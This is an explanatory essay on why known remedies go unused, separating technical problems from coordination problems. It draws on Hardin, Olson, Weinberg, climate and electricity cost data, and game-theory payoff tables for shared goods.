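# Why agreements fail when the means are known: coordination problems, technical problems and the governance of AI

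## What a technical problem and a coordination problem are

Many social problems persist although somebody knows how to reduce them. Writers on arms control, climate and artificial intelligence (AI) often explain this by separating technical problems from coordination problems. A technical problem is one that a better technique would solve without anyone changing what they want or how they deal with others. A coordination problem, in the broad sense, is one in which the parties could all do better by acting together, but their separate choices do not produce that result. The label matters in practice because a government that considers a problem technical will fund research, while one that considers it a coordination problem will seek a treaty or a law.

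Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and Herbert York, who had been chief scientist at the Pentagon, gave an early statement of the distinction. In *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban*, published a year after a treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, the oceans and outer space, Wiesner and York (1964) asked whether further technology could make either superpower safer. They argued that bigger bombs added little, that fallout shelters gave no protection against blast or fire, and that missile defence could not stop enough missiles. The defenders in the Battle of Britain won by intercepting no more than 10 percent of the attacking force, but a nuclear attacker with ten missiles for every important target succeeds if 10 percent of them arrive, so even a defence that stops 90 percent fails.

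American military power had grown steadily since the war, but so had the number of Americans whom a Soviet attack could kill or injure, from millions in the early 1950s to something like 100 million. The Soviet position was similar but worse. Wiesner and York concluded that the dilemma "has no technical solution" and that looking for one in science alone would make matters worse. They thought a solution existed and hoped the test ban was a first step towards it. But they had examined only the technology, so they showed that technical means would fail, not that negotiation would succeed.

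Four years later, the biologist Garrett Hardin used their phrase to name a category of problems. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) defined a technical solution as one that requires a change only in the techniques of the natural sciences, with little or no change in human values or morality. His example of a problem with no such solution was how to win at tick-tack-toe against an opponent who understands the game. No amount of study will help. The player can hit the opponent over the head or falsify the records, but either would mean abandoning the game.

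Hardin's tick-tack-toe example serves his purpose, but it also shows that a problem that isn't technical is not necessarily a coordination problem. In tick-tack-toe one player's win is the other's loss, so the players have nothing to gain by acting together.

Hardin's better-known case is a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it, which Hardin writes as nearly +1. The extra grazing does damage of −1, but all the herdsmen share it, so the owner bears only a fraction. He therefore adds the animal, the others reason the same way, and together they ruin the pasture. Hardin's figures need one adjustment to show this, because a gain of nearly 1 and a loss of 1 leave the group about where it began. Suppose there are ten herdsmen and each extra animal on the crowded grass does damage worth 2, shared equally. Its owner bears 0.2 and comes out 0.8 ahead,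 whatever the others do. When all ten add an animal, each gains 1 but loses 2, and ends up worse off than if everyone had held back.

Better grass would only postpone overgrazing. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning rules and charges that most of the people affected accept. One of his examples is parking meters, which a Massachusetts town covered for the Christmas shopping season, so that it stopped rationing spaces when demand was highest. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, later found groups that managed shared resources with neither state regulation nor private ownership. Hardin's remedy does not fit his definition very well, because a meter changes what drivers pay to act on their values but not the values themselves. That is a reason to define technical problems by both what people want and how they deal with one another. Hardin was writing about population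 and wanted to end the "freedom to breed", but the arithmetic of the pasture does not by itself establish that conclusion.

### Shared goods, free riders and equilibria

Street lighting does not run out the way grass does when too many animals eat it, but it raises a related difficulty. It is what economists call a public good, something that benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it. A lamp lights the pavement for every household on the street. A household that refuses to pay but still uses the light is free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving its cost to others.

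If every household reasons like that, nobody puts up the lamp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that such a street has a free-rider problem without any free riders, because there is no benefit for anyone to enjoy at the others' expense.

The dark street is also an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing only its own. A household that bought a lamp on its own would spend more than the light was worth to it. An equilibrium can also be something everybody likes. When all traffic keeps to the right, for example, no driver gains by moving to the left.

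Driving is the standard example of a coordination problem in the narrow sense, which game theorists call a pure coordination game. Everyone wants to match the others, and the only difficulty is which option to match on. The philosopher David Lewis built his 1969 theory of convention on games like this. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) gives the simplest one, in which two players each choose A or B, and both receive 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. Two friends who agree to meet "at the cathedral" in a city with two cathedrals face a similar problem. They want the same thing but lack a piece of information, which a phone call would supply. Problems like these can still involve some conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes two people whose call has dropped. Each would prefer that the other call back and pay, but would rather pay than not talk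 at all.

The broad sense also covers the pasture and the dark street. *A taxonomy of coordination problems*, an online essay, defines a coordination problem as one that a coordinated group would probably solve well, but that an individual is unlikely to take steps towards solving without coordination. Some philosophers object to this usage. The encyclopedia's entry on free riding reserves "coordination problem" for cases where people lack information, and calls cases where their interests conflict "collective action problems".

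They have a point, because the remedies differ. An announcement is enough to get two friends to the same cathedral, but it achieves nothing on the pasture, where every herdsman can know exactly what is happening and still do best by adding an animal. Still, people generally mean the broad sense when they call climate change or a race to build AI a coordination problem. That usage does no harm as long as they also ask what is keeping the parties from cooperating.

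### Why large groups supply too little

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if they are all rational. Social scientists at the time commonly assumed that they would. His example was an industry with many producers, all of whom would profit from a tariff, but somebody has to pay for the lobbying. One producer's dues make no noticeable difference to the campaign, and he will benefit from the tariff whether or not he paid, so he does not pay.

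Olson concluded that the members of a large group will not act on their common interest unless someone compels them or offers a separate reward to those who contribute. He held that this remains true "even when there is unanimous agreement" about the goal and how to reach it. His most persuasive evidence was that no major state in modern history has supported itself on voluntary contributions, even though patriotism is a powerful motive and everybody needs law and order.

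Small groups have a better chance, as David Hume saw in the eighteenth century. He wrote that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow they own in common, but a thousand will not manage it, because each will try to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. If drainage cost 30 and was worth 100 in total, each of two equal owners would receive a benefit of 50 and would pay the whole bill if necessary. With ten owners, each would receive only 10, so none would pay the whole bill. In Olson's account, even a small group usually provides less than the best amount, because a member who pays for a further improvement receives only part of the benefit. The largest member also tends to pay more than its share, because once it has paid for what it wants, the smaller members already have as much as they would have bought for themselves.

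The meadow has a fixed value, so every additional owner shrinks the others' shares. Where newcomers don't reduce anyone's benefit, though, a single member may find it worthwhile to provide the good alone, however large the group is. People are also less calculating than Olson's producers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in support of Hume's view that the wish for other people's good opinion restrains free-riding, and that this restraint weakens as groups grow. Some people, however, refuse to contribute even when they would gain from it, because they cannot bear to be the "sucker" on whom others ride.

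### From "the means exist" to "the obstacle is coordination"

With Olson in hand it is tempting to argue as follows.

1. Means of reducing the problem exist.
2. Using them would leave the parties better off.
3. The parties do not use them.
4. So the obstacle is coordination.

Climate journalism often comes close to this. An article in TIME on scaling up green technology warns that scientific progress is not enough and that the outcome depends on politicians. This argument helps make sense of inaction. In *Hobbes's difficult idea*, a university teacher complains that Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway wrote a book on climate change, *The Collapse of Western Civilization*, expressing bewilderment that people could know about the danger and not act, but never considered that it might be a collective action problem. The complaint is fair, but a coordination failure could explain the inaction without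 being its actual cause.

Induction cooktops use less energy than gas stoves, cook faster and keep kitchen air cleaner, and shops have sold them for decades. Behavioral Scientist's *Climate Change Is Getting Worse. Why Don't We See More Action?* attributes their slow uptake to the expense and inconvenience of replacing a stove, the prestige of gas among professionals, and large retailers that don't display induction models. Steps 1 to 3 seem true enough here, but a household that switches gets faster cooking and cleaner air whatever its neighbours do, so free-riding explains little of the delay.

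For larger problems, the coordination explanation has more serious rivals. One is that the know-how is missing after all, since "means exist" can refer to anything from a laboratory demonstration to a system that works at a tolerable price. Nike-Zeus, an American antimissile system, seemed to provide the means. Wiesner and York allowed that it might have worked in principle against the missiles of the early 1960s, but it would not have been fully deployed until the end of the decade, when it would have faced decoys and multiple warheads. Even complete agreement to build it would therefore not have solved the problem.

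Another rival explanation is distributive conflict, a struggle between those who would gain from a policy and those who would lose. The words "the parties" in step 2 can obscure it, because a policy can benefit a country as a whole and ruin one of its industries. If the industry is strong enough to block the policy, reassurance from other countries will not remove the obstacle. The TIME article also gives an explanation of this sort when it blames leaders who will not or cannot take on "vested fossil fuel interests". The choice of parties can also change the answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, climate change is a free-rider problem among nations, which live on through the generations, but not among individuals. People who are old and rich today would not themselves gain from restraint that mostly helps the young and the future poor.

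Beryl Crowe's *The Tragedy of the Commons Revisited* (1969) objected to Hardin that administration is weak and that people's values differ. Agreed coercion needs officials who can and will apply it. Crowe argued that a regulatory agency is typically created after a public outcry, but the public then loses interest and the organised groups it should restrain get it to serve them instead. Crowe also doubted that Americans still shared a standard for weighing what they wanted. People can compromise over interests, but they may see a compromise over values as a betrayal. Crowe's evidence is impressionistic and comes largely from the unrest of the late 1960s, but the difficulty is general. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change* similarly observes that trade-offs between cost, reliability, equity and emissions depend on what people think is fair.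 If the parties disagree about what would count as an improvement, there may be no outcome they all prefer, and so nothing to coordinate on.

A defender of the argument can reply that steps 1 and 2, read strictly, rule out most of these other explanations. If the means really work, and everyone with the power to block them really gains, then ignorance, powerful losers and clashing values cannot explain the failure. This is correct, but weak administration and inertia still could. The argument also then depends almost entirely on two premises that people tend to assert in a sentence. The explanations can also overlap. Olson's logic implies that a scattered majority will often fail to organise against a compact group of losers, and in that case the distributive conflict includes a coordination problem.

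So the steps need checking in an order that avoids wasted work. The first question is whether the technique works outside a trial, at a cost the parties can bear. The second is whether each party would gain from joint action, and whether it would gain still more by staying out. If all would gain and they still do not agree, the next step is to find the obstacle, which might be distrust, an inability to see what the others are doing, or a dispute over who pays. A government's reluctance can look like free-riding to other countries when the cause is a domestic group that would lose, so this possibility needs a separate check before anyone drafts a treaty. The last step is to design the agreement, which includes checking whether the governments concerned can carry out what they sign.

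## Checking whether the means are known and affordable

Four questions test a claim that "we already know what to do" about a problem.

1. Has the technique worked in practice?
2. Does it work outside the first trial, in other places and in other hands?
3. What does it cost at the scale the problem requires?
4. Who must be able to operate it?

When California tried to require electric cars, they worked but were not good enough for general use. In 1990 the state ordered car companies to start replacing petrol cars with electric ones, and in 2002 it backed down. According to TIME, this was because the car companies fought the rule, with help from the Bush administration, and because the best electric cars of the day could barely travel 80 miles on a charge. Anyone who looked only at the lobbying would have missed the technical problem and concluded that California lacked only political will.

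Cost at scale is harder to judge, because it usually has to be forecast. Alvin Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, expected huge nuclear plants to be desalting seawater on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years, and eventually to supply water cheap enough for farming. He was well informed, because he directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which was researching the subject. Reactors and desalination both worked, but plants combining them did not spread as he expected.

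The question about operators is how much skill or persistence a technique requires, and from how many people. Weinberg compared two effective contraceptives. The pill works only if a woman remembers to take it every day, whereas an intrauterine device takes one decision. He thought a public programme would do better with the device.

The answers also change over time. In 2008 an essay in Scientific American warned that restraining emissions without fundamentally new technologies would stifle economic growth. That was reasonable when solar power cost many times what it does now.

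### What emissions cuts cost

In 2022 the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimated that measures costing 100 dollars or less per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided could cut global emissions by at least half of their 2019 level by 2030. More than half of this cut would cost less than 20 dollars a tonne, and a smaller part would save money. The large low-cost cuts would come from solar and wind power, energy efficiency, protecting forests and other ecosystems, and releasing less methane from coal mines, oil and gas operations and waste.

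The estimate drew on about 175 sources. The IPCC warned that it had assessed each measure separately, so the emissions savings cannot necessarily be added together, and that it had left out obstacles other than cost. Those obstacles matter most where many people have to act. A company can build a wind farm, but the IPCC noted that decisions about land are spread across many owners and that changes in diet depend on billions of consumers. Cutting emissions on a million small farms may therefore have a low estimated cost and still be very hard to do.

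The estimate is now mostly of historical interest because the cuts did not happen. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) covers the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) latest annual comparison of countries' pledges with what their temperature goals require. Emissions have grown by an average of 0.8 percent a year since 2016, and in 2025 they were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. On the most ambitious path that UNEP still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. That path requires emissions to fall 18 percent below 2025 levels by 2030 and 45 percent by 2035. Current pledges, if fully carried out, would cut them by 5–8 percent by 2030 and 11–15 percent by 2035.

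Even those pledges would leave the world on course for 2.6°C of warming this century, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Policies now in force would lead to 2.8°C. The gap alone does not show a coordination failure, because it could also arise if the techniques were too expensive. UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), adds that since the 2015 Paris climate agreement, solar and wind have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Electricity is therefore worth checking separately.

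### Electricity, where the means are mostly ready

The usual measure is the levelised cost, the average cost of a unit of electricity over a plant's life, including building and financing the plant. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), gives these figures for new plants.

| Type of new plant | Levelised cost in 2025, dollars per megawatt-hour |
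|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 33 |
| Solar | 44 |
| Offshore wind | 78 |
| Solar with batteries, 95% reliable, at good sites | under 85 |
| Gas, in markets where gas is cheap | 50–60 |
| Gas, in markets such as Italy, Germany and Japan | approaching 100 |

Since 2010 the cost of solar power has fallen by 89 percent and that of onshore wind by 71 percent. More than 90 percent of the large-scale renewable capacity added in 2025 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant would have.

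That last figure is impressive but easy to read too much into. Developers build where they expect a profit, so existing projects are a favourable sample of possible ones. The comparison also covers only new plants, and running a coal station that is already paid for may be cheaper than building a solar farm. Solar power at 44 dollars is available only when the sun shines, and a supply that is nearly always available costs up to twice as much. At that price, solar is still cheaper than gas, but only where gas is expensive.

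Batteries have nevertheless quickly become much cheaper. Dardour and colleagues put the installed cost of a large four-hour battery at about 140 dollars per kilowatt-hour in 2025, nearly 30 percent lower than a year earlier and about 95 percent lower than in 2010. Prices for battery packs, which are only one part of such an installation, then rose. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) reports on a survey by the research firm BloombergNEF, which found only the second annual increase since 2010 and expects prices to fall again in 2027. Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* attributes the rise partly to soaring demand for storage. North American buyers pay 145 dollars per kilowatt-hour and Chinese buyers pay 88. Joule Post attributes the difference to tariffs, taxes and the cost of building domestic supply chains. The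 technology is the same in both places, so a large part of the North American price comes from policy.

Financing costs also affect whether a known technology is affordable. Solar equipment became cheaper in 2025, but the electricity did not, because borrowing cost more. Dardour and colleagues calculate that national conditions such as interest rates, inflation and the risk of default explain 56 percent of the variation in financing costs, while the choice of technology explains 24 percent. In many poorer countries, the binding constraint is therefore the cost of capital. Solar power that is cheap in China may not be cheap in a country with the same sunshine but a worse credit rating. A loan guarantee might help that country much more than research on better panels would.

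With those reservations, the means are known and affordable for most electricity. IRENA's *Renewable power generation records its fastest growth ever* (2026) puts renewables at 31.7 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, well past the trial stage. Cars nearly meet the same test, since electric models can now do what California's earlier ones could not.

### Steel, cement, aircraft and ships

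Cheap electricity alone does not eliminate emissions from steel or cement production. Most steelmakers who start from iron ore use coal to remove the oxygen, as well as for heat. Cement makers heat limestone, which gives off carbon dioxide whatever fuel heats the kiln. The IPCC listed industrial processes, agriculture, aviation and shipping among the sources whose emissions are hard to eliminate, and warned that some options for industry could be expensive.

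For aircraft and ships, the difficulty is carrying enough energy. The IPCC expected batteries to play only a niche role, on short trips, and found that more efficient designs would not be enough. The candidates for long distances are biofuels, hydrogen, ammonia and synthetic fuels, but the IPCC judged in 2022 that biofuels and hydrogen-based fuels still needed better production processes and lower costs. These techniques have worked somewhere, which satisfies the first question, but they are expensive at scale.

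Another possibility is to let some of these emissions continue and remove the same amount of carbon dioxide from the air. The IPCC put the cost of doing so with machines at 100 to 300 dollars a tonne. TIME's article says that scientists and engineers have already created the technologies needed, but it also acknowledges that industries such as aviation will probably depend on carbon removal. So the claim that "the tools exist" is about right for power stations and cars, but for cement and long-haul flight it is still partly a forecast. A treaty that treated all of these alike would require some industries to deploy technology that engineers have yet to make affordable.

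### When a cheaper technique makes agreement unnecessary

Cost also matters because climate negotiations share out a burden, and each country tries to make the others carry it. *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes many people's hope that research will remove this burden by making clean energy cheaper than dirty fuel, so that every country will want it.

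Suppose ten countries each need one unit of electricity. A unit of dirty power costs 50 and does 20 in damage, which the ten countries share equally. A unit of clean power costs 60. A country that switches alone pays 10 more and avoids only 2 in damage, so it stays with dirty power. If all ten switch, each pays 10 more but avoids 20 in damage. As in Hardin's pasture, the countries need an agreement.

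If the price of clean power falls to 45, each country saves 5 by switching, whatever the others do, so nobody has to negotiate. Any price below 52 is low enough, because each country also counts its own share of the damage. If clean power cost more than 70, even a joint switch would cost more than the damage it prevented. Agreement would then be pointless, and the countries would do better to fund research. They face a coordination problem only when the price is between 52 and 70, so as the price falls, the problem appears at 70 and disappears at 52.

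The same arithmetic explains why some coal stations remain open even though solar power is cheap. Suppose a country has already built its dirty plant and pays only 30 to keep it running. If clean power costs 45, closing the plant costs the country 15 and spares it only 2 of damage, so it will not act alone. If all ten countries closed their plants, each would lose 15 but avoid 20 of damage. At this price, countries don't need an agreement to make their new plants clean, but they do need one to close old plants early.

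### Weinberg's technological fix

*Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) traces the phrase "technological fix" to Weinberg in 1965. His 1966 case for such fixes starts from the claim that solving a technological problem requires far fewer decisions than solving a social one. A social problem exists because many people behave in ways that harm society, and solving it means persuading most of them to give up something now for a benefit later. By contrast, once President Roosevelt had chosen to pursue atomic energy, organising the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple. Weinberg therefore asked how often engineers could get round a social problem, either by removing it without changing anyone's attitudes or by altering it enough to make it easier to solve.

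His examples are uneven. He argued that mass production had done more against poverty than Marxist redistribution, and that safer cars would cut deaths sooner than teaching people to drive carefully. He called the hydrogen bomb the nearest thing to a quick technological fix for war, because it frightened leaders without making them kinder. He admitted that this peace was fragile and proposed civil defence to steady it. Wiesner and York, who had already dismissed shelters, had the stronger argument, because a peace based on fear still depends on how each side expects the other to act.

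Weinberg conceded that technological solutions tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another, that putting them into effect takes social action, and that "technology will never replace social engineering". In his view, they offer time and a wider choice of policies. This position is more modest than his examples suggest, and more defensible.

Weinberg did not say how to tell in advance which problems would yield. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson tried to do so in *Nature* in 2008, with three rules that Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* sets out:

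- The technology must largely contain within itself the link between cause and effect that turns the problem into the solution.
- People must be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial standards.
- Research helps most when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Vaccines satisfy all three. A vaccine carries most of what is needed to prevent the disease, so it works even in what Sarewitz and Nelson called a notoriously dysfunctional American health system. Its benefit is clear enough that doctors, parents, schools, insurers and manufacturers cooperate without settling their other differences. And researchers have been improving the same basic device for more than two centuries. Sarewitz and Nelson contrasted vaccines with teaching children to read, where know-how depends on training, incentives and organisation to take effect.

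The rule about clear benefits matters for coordination because a fix that visibly works gives people with different interests a reason to act together. A good technique can therefore solve part of the coordination problem that its own use creates. The rule about cause and effect is a stricter version of the question about operators, since people need less know-how to use a technique that has it built in.

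The rules are harder to apply than to state. Hill reports in *Three rules for technological fixes* that Sarewitz and Nelson applied them to climate change and recommended research into capturing carbon dioxide from the air over research into low-carbon energy. Air capture fits the first rule because it acts on the gas itself and doesn't require people to change how they use energy. But solar panels also had a standard core to improve and an obvious measure of success, and they have since become one of the cheapest sources of new power, while air capture was still expensive when the IPCC assessed it. None of the three rules mentions price. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz propose using the rules to screen technologies within a wider process of choice. That seems about right, because the rules can eliminate a poor candidate but cannot identify the best one.

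### Does technology end most shared harms?

The online essay *Most Externalities are Solved with Technology, Not Coordination* makes a much stronger claim than Weinberg's. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who causes it, such as smoke from a neighbour's chimney. The essay argues that such harms usually subside only after somebody invents a technique that makes the harmless option cheap or attractive to the people causing the harm.

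Its main case is Pittsburgh, which burned coal for nearly everything and was known as the "smoky city". Campaigners got a smoke law passed in 1941, but the city put off enforcing it until 1947 to help wartime production, and industry won concessions. Meanwhile, a new pipeline brought natural gas, and utilities' gas sales rose from $67 million in 1938 to $140 million in 1948. Diesel locomotives replaced coal-burning ones. Hours of heavy smoke had been falling since well before the law.

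The essay's best argument holds regardless of who deserves the credit. Even if Pittsburgh had coordinated perfectly in 1905, its people would still have had to choose between dirty air and too little energy, because coal was what they had. People who cooperate can find the best available option, but they need a new technique to add a better one. This is correct, and people tend to forget it when they regard every persistent problem as a failure of will.

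One reader asked what justified the word "most", and another participant in the discussion knew of no systematic analysis. A list of harms that technology ended proves little, because someone else could list harms that laws and customs ended. Some of the examples are also doubtful. Kerosene did replace whale oil in lamps, but whalers killed far more whales in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, and a moratorium on commercial whaling has been in force since the 1980s. The essay itself gives leaded petrol as a counterexample, since removing the lead required government emissions rules.

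Critics in the same discussion replied that people had cooperated to pay for much of the technology. Solar panels became cheap after decades of publicly funded research and subsidies, which voters supported largely out of concern for the environment. One reader doubted that the ban on CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, owed more to available substitutes than to political action.

This reply is strong, but it conflates cooperation within a country with cooperation between countries. A government that taxes its citizens to subsidise solar power overcomes free-riding within its borders by compulsion, much as Olson said a state must, and it doesn't need any other country's consent. Dardour and colleagues attribute the latest fall in solar module prices, by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly to a huge expansion of factories in China, which left manufacturers with thin margins.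 Buyers everywhere gained from the lower prices without an international agreement. Where one large country expects to profit from developing a technique, the rest of the world may get it without a treaty.

Neither side measures how much of the fall in price is due to public money, so that part of the dispute remains open. Policy clearly still matters. Investment in clean-technology factories has roughly halved since 2023, which Dardour and colleagues attribute to the rollback of American subsidies and to Chinese efforts to curb overcapacity. The economist Scott Barrett expected a revolution in climate technology in any case, but thought its nature would depend on the institutions countries built.

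Asking whether a technique benefits its user is more useful than counting examples. Natural gas heated Pittsburgh's homes with less indoor dirt, and solar panels lower a utility's costs, so each can spread once it is cheap enough. A catalytic converter does nothing for the driver who pays for it. Capturing carbon dioxide from a cement kiln or the open air likewise does nothing for whoever pays, unless someone wants to buy the gas. Better engineering can make capture cheaper, which makes it easier for governments to agree to pay, but without a buyer for the gas, someone will always have to require the work or pay for it.

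## Working out what each party gains and loses

Parties may have quite different reasons for not using a technique that works and is affordable. A payoff table helps to tell those reasons apart by listing each party's choices and what each party would gain or lose under every combination of choices.

Suppose two countries, North and South, share a polluted lake, and each must decide whether to build a sewage plant. A plant costs its builder 3 and makes the lake cleaner, which is worth 2 to each country. If North builds alone, it pays 3 for a benefit of 2 and ends up 1 worse off, while South gains 2 and pays nothing. If both build, each pays 3 for a benefit of 4 and ends up 1 better off.

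| | South builds | South does not build |
|---|---|---|
| **North builds** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **North does not build** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The columns of the table show South's two choices. If South builds a plant, North gets 1 by building and 2 by not building. If South does not build, North gets −1 by building and 0 by not building. North does better by not building in both cases, and the same is true for South. So neither builds and both get 0, although each would get 1 if both built. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party does better by not cooperating whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone cooperate.

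Most mistakes are in the table's entries, because reading the table is mechanical. The numbers should reflect what the parties want, not what an analyst thinks they ought to want. Anomaly (2009) makes this objection to Scott Barrett in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book of the same name. Barrett argued that international bans on medical cloning and genetic enhancement could be global public goods, but it is unclear how many people have any opinion on the subject. An analyst who enters a benefit for countries that see none will mistake a disagreement for a coordination problem.

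Each row of the table must also stand for one definite action, or nobody can compare the rows. Holzinger, in *Common Goods, Matrix Games and Institutional Response*, criticises an earlier model in which "contribute" could mean paying the whole cost, a share of it or whatever the player had, depending on what the other player did. Holzinger also excludes from the table whether a party can afford to act. A country without the money for a plant has no decision to make, and a loan will help it more than a promise from its neighbour.

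### One lake, five games

Holzinger argues that the game a shared good produces has to be worked out from the costs and benefits, and that it is not always a prisoner's dilemma, as people often assume. In the lake example, the game changes with what the plants achieve, even if a plant always costs 3.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, talking does not help, because each country would like to promise a plant and then not build it. A fine of 1.5 for not building would solve this. A country without a plant would get 0.5 instead of 2 if its neighbour built, and −1.5 instead of 0 if its neighbour did not, so building would be better in both cases. But nobody has the authority to collect a fine from two sovereign countries. Suppose instead that each can punish the other, but only after building its own plant. If neither builds, neither is punished, and neither wants to go first. This penalty turns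 the prisoner's dilemma into an **assurance game**, in which each party wants to cooperate if it is confident that the others will.

The countries sharing the lake can also face an assurance game even without a penalty. Suppose the water becomes safe to drink only if both countries treat their sewage. Safe water is worth 5 to each country, and one plant alone brings no benefit.

| | South builds | South does not build |
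|---|---|---|
| **North builds** | 2, 2 | −3, 0 |
| **North does not build** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

North wants to build if South does, but would waste 3 by building alone. Both countries building is an equilibrium, and so is neither building. The game is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare.

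If North thinks that South will build with probability *p*, building brings North 5*p* − 3 on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 60 percent. The same is true for South. Anything that raises each country's confidence above that level is enough. For example, North could let South's engineers visit the site, or the two could build in stages so that neither ever has much at risk. A fine is unnecessary because neither country is tempted to cheat.

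**Chicken** arises when one plant provides most of the benefit. Suppose the first plant is worth 4 to each country because it removes the worst of the pollution, and a second adds only 2.

| | South builds | South does not build |
|---|---|---|
| **North builds** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **North does not build** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The name comes from a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. North would build alone rather than live with a filthy lake, but it would much prefer South to build instead. Each country therefore has a reason to declare that it will never build, and if both stick to that, both get 0. Reassurance makes matters worse, because the surer North is that South will build, the less reason North has to build. A fine of more than 1 for not building would make both build. Without a fine, the countries could agree in advance which of them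 builds and have the other pay part of the cost. If North built and South paid it 1.5, each would get 2.5.

Once they have plants, the countries need a common way to measure what flows into the lake. If any method will do as long as both use it, they are playing a **pure coordination game**.

| | South uses method A | South uses method B |
|---|---|---|
| **North uses method A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **North uses method B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

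Like the two friends looking for the cathedral, these parties lack only a piece of information. An announcement or a convention supplies it, and nobody has to enforce the result.

More often, each side already prefers a different method. If North's laboratories use method A and South's use method B, the side that switches bears the cost of retraining.

| | South uses method A | South uses method B |
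|---|---|---|
| **North uses method A** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **North uses method B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Game theorists call this the **battle of the sexes**, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. Both countries prefer either method to no agreement, and once they have settled on one, neither gains by breaking away. The obstacle is that they disagree about which method to choose. They can resolve this by dividing the gains. If they choose method A and North pays South 1, each gets 2. North could instead concede to South on another issue.

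An inspector would greatly help the countries in the assurance game but would hardly help the two laboratories. A side payment would settle the laboratories' dispute, but in the prisoner's dilemma the recipient could take the money and still not build the plant, unless the payment was conditional on building it.

Holzinger acknowledges that tables with two players and two choices greatly simplify real problems. Those problems usually have more parties and more options, and their costs and benefits are hard to measure. Parties who deal with each other repeatedly may also have many possible equilibria. Holzinger argues that a small table shows the structure clearly, and that an analyst can then check whether it survives when the assumptions are relaxed. Starting with a small table is reasonable, provided that somebody does this check.

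### From two countries to a hundred

With many parties, a formula is easier to use than a table. Suppose that a party that acts loses *c* and gives a benefit of *b* to each of *n* parties, including itself. A party that acts alone gets *b* − *c*. If everyone acts, each gets *nb* − *c*. When *b* is less than *c* but *nb* is greater than *c*, nobody acts alone, though all would gain from acting together. The parties are then in a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

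With 100 identical countries, *b* = 1 and *c* = 3.5, a country that acts alone gives up 3.5 for a benefit of 1, a net loss of 2.5. If all 100 act, each receives 100 and gives up 3.5, a net gain of 96.5. Joint action makes every country much better off, but it does not last without something to sustain it. A country that stays out while the other 99 act receives 99 and gives up nothing, so it does 2.5 better than if it had joined, and this advantage is the same however many others take part.

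The ten countries choosing between dirty and clean power had the same problem, with *c* at 10 and *b* at 2, until cheaper clean power brought *c* below *b*. A larger group raises *nb* but doesn't change *b*, so a problem can become more worth solving without anyone becoming more willing to start.

Countries can gain from cooperating even if not all of them take part. If four of the 100 countries acted together, each would receive 4 and give up 3.5, for a net gain of 0.5, while the other 96 would each receive 4 without giving up anything. Whether a group of four or forty would keep cooperating depends on the agreement between its members.

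In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett points out that no world government can compel countries to contribute, so agreements between them must be self-enforcing. He adds that differences between countries make public goods easier to provide. In the example, a country with *b* = 5 would gain 1.5 by acting alone, so it wouldn't need to wait for the others.

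### Total effort, weakest links and best shots

The formula assumes that every unit of effort does the same amount of good, whoever supplies it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that writers on public goods had usually assumed this, and described alternatives. Under a weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much of the good as the smallest contributor supplies, while under a best-shot rule, everyone gets as much as the largest contributor supplies.

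Barrett developed a similar classification for goods that countries share and added mutual restraint, a good that countries provide by not doing something. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, reproduces his table, which includes a judgement on whether agreements are hard to enforce.

| What supply depends on | Example | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Cutting emissions | Yes |
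| The weakest contributor | Eradicating a disease | Yes, unless countries only need to coordinate |
| The single best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Not normally |
| Mutual restraint | Banning nuclear tests | Yes |

Emissions fit the formula closely. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a tonne saved in one country makes up for a tonne released in another. It does little harm if small countries stay out, and Anomaly remarks that the world could limit climate change without Monaco or Montenegro. Unfortunately, every country can use the same fact as an excuse not to cut its own emissions.

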